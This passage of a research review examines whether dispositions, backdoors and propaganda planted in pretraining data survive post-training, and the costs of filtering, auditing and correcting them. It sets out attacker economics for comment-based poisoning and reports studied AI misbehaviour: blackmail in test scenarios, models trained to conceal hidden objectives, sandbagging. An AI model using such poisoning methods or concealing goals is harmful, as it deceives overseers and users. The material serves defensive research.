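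Another of their experiments used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents scored 56 on the animal questions, and the control scored 45. The animal-document model also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and that difference was still statistically significant after instruction training.

Tice and colleagues found much higher retention. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this is because Tice and colleagues started from base models, whereas they added documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned. But SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which did start from a base model. The amount of text may matter more. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of documents, while Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also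 updated only a small set of added weights, which could have made the change easier to undo.

In the base-model experiment, compassion survived RL much better than SFT when a general model of answer quality scored the responses. RL, which trains a model on its own responses, also tended to preserve more of the seeding in Hu and colleagues' experiments with documents about cheating.

Nutter and colleagues also found that a value can persist when post-training neglects it. They trained a model seeded with documents about animal welfare on forty times as many SFT examples as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used, and it still showed clearly more concern for animal welfare than its control. Unrelated training can clearly weaken a value it never mentions, but developers can't count on this.

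### What post-training reaches by default

Ordinary post-training reliably shapes an assistant's positions on topics that people often ask about, at least in direct answers and in the languages that the training examples cover. This happens even if nobody is trying to correct anything, because the examples on these topics have to contain some position, even if it is a neutral one. Post-training would therefore work against a campaign to make English-language chatbots openly oppose immigration, but not against one to make them recall a dispute between two small companies in a certain way.

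The effect of post-training is harder to predict for broad values that post-training examples rarely address, such as concern for animals, because these values affect answers to many kinds of question and training on other subjects can disturb them. A specific fact affects very few answers, so it is more likely to survive post-training, provided that it is plausible and little else in the corpus contradicts it. The same is true of most commercial claims, and of a government's account of itself in a language that few other publishers use.

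Developers can change a model's positions on these subjects if they deliberately train it on them. In Waight and colleagues' comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered 99% of the questions more favourably to China than GPT-4o did, in English as well as Chinese. According to Haslett and colleagues (2025), whom Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite, Chinese models tend to take American centre-left positions except on topics that China censors. Deliberate training on those topics would explain both results, although different pretraining data could also have contributed.

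Others change the training data instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its corpus. The paper cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data rather than to attract readers. The filters use lists of known sites for every language and also screen Russian text by topic. Topic screening can catch copies on unlisted sites, which matters if most copies of Russian state text are on third-party sites, as most copies of Chinese state text are. But it works only for topics that the developers already know to be contested.

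## Whether overriding removes seeded material or only hides it

Developers who filter propaganda out of a corpus, as TildeOpen's did, can expect the model to have learned little from it, while those who rely on post-training know only that the model has stopped repeating it. The material may still be in the weights, and it could resurface if a customer fine-tunes the model on, say, a few thousand insurance letters and undoes some of the post-training. It could also resurface without further training, in situations that post-training never covered. Claude's blackmail in office scenarios, after safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, may be an example.

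### The theory that models spring back

Tice and colleagues based their suspicion that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining on *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its theory treats training as compression. Text that a model predicts well needs a short code. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Lower training loss therefore means better compression. A model has limited capacity, so it can't compress everything equally well, and it shortens the total code more by favouring the larger dataset.

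Call the pretraining data *D*₁, the alignment data *D*₂ and the data from some later fine-tuning *D*₃. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, and *l* the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂. With γ₁ and γ₂ as scores for how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

when *k* is very large and *l* very small. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". So as new data come in, the model's fit to the alignment data should change about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. They call the tendency elasticity.

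Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, so *k* is about 130. If we ignore the constant, fine-tuning that lengthened the code for web text by 0.001 bits per token would lengthen the code for post-training text by 0.13 bits per token. The model would lose much of its assistant training before it noticeably lost anything it had learned from the web.

The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. The setup also has the model compress all three datasets at once, whereas in real training the model sees them in order and the latest data usually have the most influence.

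The proof has a more serious problem. It concludes that both scores rise as new data come in, but under the paper's own assumptions they must move in opposite directions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the probabilities that the two datasets give to a response, scaled to average 1, and let *X* be the probability in the mixture. Before any new data arrive, *X* = (*kX*₁ + *X*₂)/(*k* + 1), and each score changes at a rate proportional to the average of *Xᵢ*/*X*, minus 1. It follows that

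$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = 0 \quad \text{at } l = 0$$

The alignment score does change *k* times as fast, but with the opposite sign. This is missing from the published proof because the proof drops the alignment data from a denominator, where their contribution is as large as the result. The paper defines a higher score as better compression, and when *k* is large the alignment score is the one that rises, so in this model a little unrelated data makes the alignment data slightly easier to predict. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to remove alignment, and the evidence for elasticity has to come from experiments.

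Even if the theorem were sound, elasticity wouldn't protect most planted text. Pretraining data as a whole vastly outweigh post-training data, but the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack total only about a hundred-thousandth of Olmo 3's post-training tokens. If those documents were treated as a separate dataset, the model would retain them less strongly than the post-training data. Elasticity would protect a planted claim only if much of the corpus agreed with it.

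### Experiments on reversion

To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues saved snapshots of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B at three points during SFT, using three different datasets. They then trained earlier snapshots on responses written by later ones, and later snapshots on responses written by earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But a later snapshot has already passed through the earlier stage, so the earlier responses may be familiar to it even if it has no tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior. Every snapshot had also had some SFT, so the experiment didn't test a return to the base model.

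In a second experiment, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on the most positive reviews or safe answers started out best, but their performance fell fastest and levelled off below that of the others. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern, as did models whose second round of training used DPO.

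These results show that a small amount of contrary data can undo alignment quickly, which is consistent with the effect of 164 examples on the charter-following clerks. But they don't show that pretraining causes the reversion. A model that has learned to write only glowing reviews assigns a very low probability to a hostile one, so each hostile review in training produces a large correction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity theory but reports that reversion comes disproportionately from examples like these, where the model's predictions differ most from the training targets. When Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded in the other direction. Elasticity can explain this if the pretrained model lies between the two extremes, but the size of the corrections can explain it too.

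The earlier training also leaves its own trace. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive reviews, then reversed the training until their scores returned to the starting level. The reversed models still predicted the positive reviews better than the base model did, and the difference grew with the amount of positive training. A pull towards pretraining alone can't explain this.

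The experiments support the theorem only loosely, because they measure sentiment and safety scores rather than the *k*-fold ratio it predicts. Ji and colleagues also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

### Further training on harmless data

Most customers who fine-tune a model aren't trying to undo its safety training, so fine-tuning on harmless data is a fairer test of whether a disposition returns by itself. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, in about 1.86 million conversations. Whatever their pretraining data, the models mostly kept the rates of bad choices they had at the end of post-training, and none returned to its rate from before post-training.

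In December 2025 the same researchers reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar training, the models pretrained on ordinary web text or negative documents seemed to return to their old rates of bad choices, while the filtered and positively seeded models stayed well behaved. The pattern disappeared when they used about six times as much data and a slightly different mix. They concluded that they had mostly been overinterpreting noise, so the earlier claim isn't good evidence of elasticity.

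The new result is weaker than it seems for the model trained on ordinary web text, because post-training had hardly lowered that model's rate and there was little to revert. The negatively seeded model is more informative because its rate had fallen by nearly half, and the reduction lasted. But the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining. Training on unfamiliar text, such as a customer's insurance letters, might change them in ways that familiar material doesn't.

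Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently better or worse than the rest. If the negative documents had left a hidden disposition, one might expect the model trained on them to become misaligned more readily. But the harmful advice may have been strong enough to mask any difference, and comparing final misalignment rates can't show which model changed sooner.

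Tests for reversion also need an untreated model as a control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several ways of training models to ignore misleading hints, then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions for 125 steps. Models trained with every method seemed to relapse, but the original, untreated model also began to follow more hints. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the relapse in the Gemma models was indistinguishable from zero.

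Seeded material that a developer has suppressed could still return after harmless training. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites research in which content that models seemed to have unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning. Whether seeded material returns probably depends on how the developer suppressed it and what the later data contain.

### What stays in the weights

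Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning can stop a model from producing something long before the model stops understanding it. They pretrained small models on strings from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of these expansions (half, in the main example). The models soon produced almost none of the missing expansions, but when one appeared in a string, they still predicted what followed nearly as well as possible. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps, until random drift in the weights wore it away. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

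The time needed to suppress a form was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, but the time needed to lose the understanding was inversely proportional to the square of that rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to loss, so a developer who fine-tunes at a lower rate gets a longer period in which the material is hidden but intact. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss.

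But a model can understand a behaviour without being disposed to do it. An honest assistant has to recognise a cover-up to report one, so a developer wouldn't want to erase everything the model knows about hiding mistakes. Luo and colleagues show that the ingredients of a suppressed behaviour can survive, which makes a return possible, but they don't show that the inclination survives too.

How long a habit stays suppressed depends partly on the training method. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints towards wrong answers, which it did on 70% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. SFT cut this to 6% and standard RL to 7%. They then trained the models further, on hint-following examples or on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples, and found that SFT often left the habit easy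 to reactivate. Their own RL method starts the model partway through a bad response and rewards it for recovering. It cut the rate to 2% and gave the lowest reactivation in most settings. But for a smaller Qwen model, SFT held up better under heavy further training on hint-following examples. All of these habits came from fine-tuning, so habits seeded in pretraining may behave differently.

If knowledge returns quickly with fine-tuning, that doesn't prove it was only hidden, since a model may also learn quickly what it never knew. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning on medical text different models need to match a model trained on unfiltered data. At about a billion parameters, a model whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining needed 20 times as much as one that had never read the filtered-out text. A model that underwent unlearning after pretraining needed about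 1.5 times as much. By this measure, unlearning after pretraining came close to removing the knowledge, even though it was easy to reverse. Medical knowledge may be a poor guide to habits and values, but the same comparison would work for them.

### Adding a belief to a finished model

Nutter and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by inserting a belief after post-training had finished. They trained a base model on synthetic documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the post-trained version of the same model. They call this grafting:

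$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here θ is a model's weights and Δ is the change the documents made to them. One might expect this to resemble seeding before post-training because the right-hand side starts with the base model, adds the seeding, then adds the change that post-training made.

Grafting instilled the beliefs. Qwen3-14B gave the companies and other things invented in the documents a 25% chance of being real before grafting and a 98% chance afterwards, slightly higher than when Nutter and colleagues trained the finished assistant directly on the documents. For five false facts, a belief score rose from 10 to 82 out of 100, compared with 93 for direct training. Grafting also worked on versions of Olmo 3 that had been through SFT, DPO and RL, and on a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek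 model.

Nutter and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is "largely orthogonal" to what post-training changes, meaning that the two barely interfere with each other. If so, ordinary post-training leaves a seeded belief intact and functional, rather than removing or hiding it.

But the formula assumes that post-training would change a seeded model in the same way it changed the unseeded one. Real post-training starts from the seeded weights, so the changes it makes can depend on them. For instance, it can correct a response that the seeding produced. Nutter and colleagues didn't run SFT or RL on the grafted models, which may be why the grafted model did so much better in the blackmail retest than the one post-trained after seeding.

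Their experiment with animal-welfare documents allows a more direct check, because they also seeded a model before SFT. The seeded and grafted models both gave the invented names in the documents about a 95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for the control. But the grafted model scored 72 on concern for animals, while the seeded model scored 46. SFT seems to have weakened the value but not the factual belief, which agrees with evidence from other experiments. The experiment used only a fraction of the SFT data a commercial developer would use, and no RL.

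Personas may interact with post-training more than facts do. When the researchers trained the base model on conversations with bad medical or financial advice and grafted the weight change onto the assistant, it showed almost no broad misalignment, compared with 15 to 17% after direct training. Misalignment reached similar rates only when they multiplied the weight change by 2.5 or 3. They attribute the weak effect to a mismatch between the weights the change was learned on and the weights it was added to, and they saw the same problem with other conversational data. So the format of the data, rather than the persona, may explain the weak effect.

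### When hiding is enough

If a seeded disposition never shows, a developer may reasonably not care whether it remains in the weights. In a harmless case described in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers drilled a model on repeated worked solutions, then trained it to give only answers. Its typical response shrank to 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for a model that had seen each solution once. Twenty updates of training on how to reason closed 97% of the resulting performance gap, so the ability had only been suppressed. But the paper describes the reasoning as "gone in practice" for anyone who fine-tunes the model and stops there. A seeded habit of hiding mistakes could likewise remain in the weights but never show if the developer trains the model no further.

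This argument works well for a homework helper whose developer keeps the weights private, controls all later training and repeats its tests after every update. Users ask roughly the kinds of questions the developer tested, and an occasional lapse does limited harm. Further work to erase the last traces of the seeded material would bring those users little benefit.

Hiding seeded material fails as a safeguard once the weights are public, because some people will train the model to bring the behaviour back. It is also a weak safeguard when thousands of customers fine-tune private copies that the developer never tests. An agent with access to a company's servers can meet situations unlike any in the tests, and a backdoor can stay inactive through every test until its trigger appears. Repeating the tests helps only if the developer knows which behaviour to look for.

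Developers also have to repeat the suppression each time they post-train the same base model again, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o's base model. A new post-training recipe might leave out the examples that had kept a seeded disposition hidden.

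## What overriding costs, and who has to pay

A developer with the right corrective examples can reuse them each time it post-trains a model, but someone has to notice the problem before the developer can write them. The person who planted the text doesn't have to do that work, so comparing how much text each side needs can make overriding look easier than it is.

### Planted text against corrective text

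In the trading-ship experiment, Baines and colleagues seeded a motive with 190 million tokens and largely reversed it with 164 examples. The two plausible figures for the size of those examples are 80,000 and 180,000 tokens, which gives

$$\frac{190{,}000{,}000}{180{,}000} \approx 1{,}060 \qquad \frac{190{,}000{,}000}{80{,}000} \approx 2{,}380$$

Seeding therefore took 1,000 to 2,400 times as many tokens as correcting. If we count each document once rather than the four times the model trained on it, the ratio is still 260 to 590.

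Hu and colleagues, who put backdoors into agents that run commands, got a weak effect from much less text. Their smallest successful dose was 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus:

$$100{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000005 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

After clean post-training, the one model trained at this dose still issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each. A backdoor this unreliable may be of little use to an attacker, but none of the developer's examples were aimed at removing it.

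Tokens aren't the main expense for either side, though. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 20 million tokens of synthetic documents. At that price, the text for the small backdoor would cost $2 and the text for the trading-ship motive $760. Getting the text into a training corpus is harder than paying for it.

Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it is to plant text in pretraining data by commenting on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they swapped planted text into these pages, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed filters like Olmo 3's. An attempt to plant a comment on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the corpus. They calculate that an attacker would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents in, enough for the gibberish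 backdoor.

That count includes pages without comments, which a seeder would skip. On pages with comments, the chance is about 4%, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments and 2,500 documents roughly 63,000. Removing duplicate pages didn't help in the researchers' test, since each comment sits on a different page. The real numbers are probably higher, because the researchers only simulated the posting. Some sites would block real comments, and the next crawl might not visit the same pages. The numbers would be much higher if a backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus rather than a fixed number of documents. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is 59 times the size of Hu and colleagues' corpus, so matching the share that 2,500 documents make up in their corpus would take nearly 150,000 documents, or almost 4 million comments.

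Someone needs to seed the data only once, but every developer that uses the same crawl may have to find and correct the effects separately. Common Crawl, a public crawl, supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3 and all of those in the FineWeb corpus.

### A simple model of the developer's choice

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows which costs matter most to a developer. Suppose that planted text has seeded *n* dispositions, and that each costs *d* to discover and *f* to correct. Correcting them one at a time costs

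$$n(d + f)$$

The developer could instead filter the corpus at a cost of *K*, which covers computing, labelled examples and any loss of useful text. If the filter misses a share *q* of the dispositions, the developer still has to discover and correct those, so the total is

$$K + qn(d + f)$$

Filtering is cheaper when *K* is less than (1 − *q*)*n*(*d* + *f*).

Let a correction cost $5,000 and a filter $100,000. Users will notice a rude persona on the first day, so *d* is close to zero, while finding a hidden backdoor might cost $300,000. For one disposition of each kind, the totals are:

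| | Visible persona | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted override | $5,000 | $305,000 |
| Filter that misses 20% | $101,000 | $161,000 |
| Filter that misses 90% | $104,500 | $374,500 |

For the persona, the choice between filtering and override depends on *K*. Even a perfect filter would have to prevent more than 20 such personas to be worth its cost. For the backdoor, the choice depends on *d* and hardly at all on *f*, since doubling *f* would raise the cost of targeted override by less than 2%. The filter costs less than override if it has less than about a two-thirds chance of missing the backdoor.

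These totals overstate the benefit of filtering, because a developer pays for an audit whether or not there is anything to find. The developer also can't tell what the filter missed. If it audits the model just as thoroughly after filtering, the filter saves only the cost of corrections, which is small. The remaining reason to filter would be to prevent harm from dispositions that the audit would have missed.

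A filter can catch most planted documents and still fail to stop the model from learning the disposition. If a filter removes 98% of 25,000 documents carrying the gibberish backdoor, 500 get through, twice as many as the attack needs. Hu and colleagues similarly say that filters would have to catch almost every planted document.

### How hard hidden dispositions are to find

Researchers estimate *d* by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score responses during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026)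 reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected the hidden objective, a form of reward hacking.

Finding the common theme of 52 beliefs takes much less work than finding each one separately, so *d* per disposition can fall when one campaign plants many related claims. *Diff Mining* tests an automated way to find such themes by looking for words that became more probable during fine-tuning. On the same model, the top results included "Kotlin" (a programming language that one belief concerned), "chocolate" and "AI". But the method needs a version of the model from before the seeding. If the planted text was in the pretraining corpus, no such version exists unless the developer trains one.

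Sheshadri and colleagues automated the auditing. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the models on 40,000 documents describing their behaviour and half on example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, which wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

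| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, including control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and many raw text prompts, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |

Auditors with tools for reading the model's internal activity did worse than those with the three best prompting tools. A developer can run any of these tools on its own model, but outsiders with only a commercial chat window can't.

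The training method made a large difference. With raw text prompts, the auditor succeeded 86.6% of the time on the document-trained models that had received the weaker training against confession. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 points. This offers only limited encouragement to developers worried about planted documents, because the researchers trained on these documents after all of Llama's ordinary training, and every document concerned one behaviour of one named model. Similar text scattered through trillions of tokens would probably be less likely to surface when the model continues a raw prompt.

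One hidden behaviour resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. When the auditor could have the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 investigations of a model trained on conversations. So an auditor can sometimes get a model to reveal its trigger, at least when the trigger is something a user might naturally say.

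The investigations are cheap. A hundred would require a small model to write at most 2.5 million tokens, and a stronger auditor might succeed more often. Checking the guesses would cost more. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and the researchers knew the right answer. A developer would have to test all ten guesses from each investigation, and the model may have nothing wrong with it. Repeating the audit may not help, because success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

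*d* can be high even when *f* is close to zero. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one model correctly, or two when they were allowed to train the models. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task made all the underperforming models show their full ability.

### What filtering and positive documents cost

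The most detailed figures for *K* come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text related to biological weapons out of a 550-billion-token corpus before training 6.9-billion-parameter models. A keyword list flagged documents, and a small classifier then selected which of these to remove. Developing and running this filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

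The share was larger when measured in machine time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, using about 20,000 chip-hours per model, so filtering would add about 14%. The chips may have been idle for much of the filtering run, since the keyword search doesn't need them. Both shares should fall for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

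Building a filter also requires examples of the content to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already collected for a set of tests on biosecurity and other hazards. Those tests cost more than $200,000 to create. A developer worried about propaganda or stories of scheming AIs could collect examples too. But nobody can collect examples of a campaign they haven't heard of, so *K* already includes part of the cost of discovery.

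Putting more effort into the filter reduces the loss of harmless text. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist without a classifier, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' keywords alone would have removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, but adding a classifier at a lenient setting reduced that to 0.9%. Neither team found much harm to general ability. Average scores fell from 49% to 48% in Tice and colleagues' tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the filtered models' average scores ranged from half a point below the unfiltered model's to almost two points above it.

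Filtering pretraining data comes close to removing the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards they compared could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. This resistance matters most for models with public weights. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

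O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not for general inclinations such as toxicity. A planted fact or backdoor is this kind of precise knowledge, but a filter would have trouble recognising it. They may be too pessimistic about inclinations, since Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI made their models choose bad options less often.

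A developer can also add text about well-behaved AIs, which requires no search for bad text at all. Tice and colleagues' models with such documents lost 2 to 4 points of average ability:

| Pretraining text | Average score | General knowledge (MMLU) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 49% | 53% | 66% |
| Positive documents throughout | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 47% | 47% | 58% |
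| Positive documents after midtraining | 47% | 47% | 63% |

Some of this may be noise, because each condition had only one training run. The researchers also point out that the creators of the original web mix had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. At the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues paid for part of the documents, all 5.5 billion tokens would cost less than $3,000. Losing 4 points would cost a company that competes on ability far more. The documents also wouldn't correct a false date or remove a backdoor.

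The compute required depends heavily on when the developer discovers the planted text. If that happens only after pretraining, filtering the text out means pretraining again, which would take most of the 20,000 chip-hours for Tice and colleagues' small models. Adding positive documents after midtraining would take about one billion tokens of extra training, or roughly 36 chip-hours at the same rate. Targeted post-training usually takes even less compute, so it is the obvious choice for a known problem.

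### Whether overriding is free

The post-training that developers have to do anyway can override some dispositions, without anyone having to discover them or write examples about them. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in the pretraining data of small models. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, about 520,000 planted tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand by 11 points. After SFT on ordinary chat and safety examples, only 2 points remained. With a hundred times as much planted text, SFT reduced the effect from 19 points to less than 3.

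The two largest models also kept less of the effect than the smaller ones. At the highest dose, the model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%, the one with 709 million kept 4% and the one with 1.3 billion kept 14%. This is evidence against the idea that commercial claims generally survive because post-training doesn't address them. It is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted product preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of brands, with 20 held-out questions for each, so the small effects left after SFT could be noise, but a fall from 19 points to 3 is probably real.

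Ordinary post-training therefore reduces *n* without extra work, but not to zero. At the full dose and with an ordinary-looking trigger, Hu and colleagues' backdoor was as strong after RL as after SFT. Tice and colleagues' standard safety data barely changed how often the model trained on ordinary web text chose deception or power-seeking. A developer would have to add examples written only to override those dispositions.

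The dispositions that survive post-training are also likely to be harder to find than the ones that disappear. Post-training data and routine tests tend to cover the same kinds of conversation, so the tests may miss whatever the training doesn't reach. Routine chat tests, for example, missed the change in how Baines and colleagues' model assigned crews. Overriding that takes no extra work can therefore reduce the number of seeded dispositions while raising the average effort needed to find one that remains.

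### Choosing a target and dividing a budget

A conspicuous persona is a poor target for someone who wants to corrupt future assistants, because users will report it and a few hundred well-chosen examples may reverse it, however much text went into planting it. An obscure claim is less likely to be corrected but influences few people. A backdoor is hard to find but useless to an attacker with no particular victim or action in mind. The most attractive targets are probably claims that many people ask about but developers don't test, such as commercial or political ones. Graf and colleagues warn that planting claims is easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the corpus.

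A developer who notices that published stories about trustworthy AIs have influenced its model has no reason to remove that influence, and may prefer to write better documents of its own.

Developers should spend little on making corrections more efficient, because *f* is already small. They should instead make sure post-training covers the conduct they care about most, including conduct that standard datasets leave out, such as deception by the AI itself. This requires more examples but no search for planted text. Further spending on auditing would reduce *d*, especially if developers shared what they found, since the same planted pages can affect all of them.

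Some corpus filters also work even if nobody knows what text was planted. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments when extracting text from pages, giving less weight to sites that let anyone post, and comparing successive crawls to spot newly added comments. These measures would discard useful discussion by real people, and they wouldn't stop a seeder who runs a website.

Website owners could make seeding harder by requiring people to log in before commenting or by limiting how often they can post. WordPress accounts for about 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. But these measures would inconvenience the sites, and most of the benefit would go to AI developers and their users.
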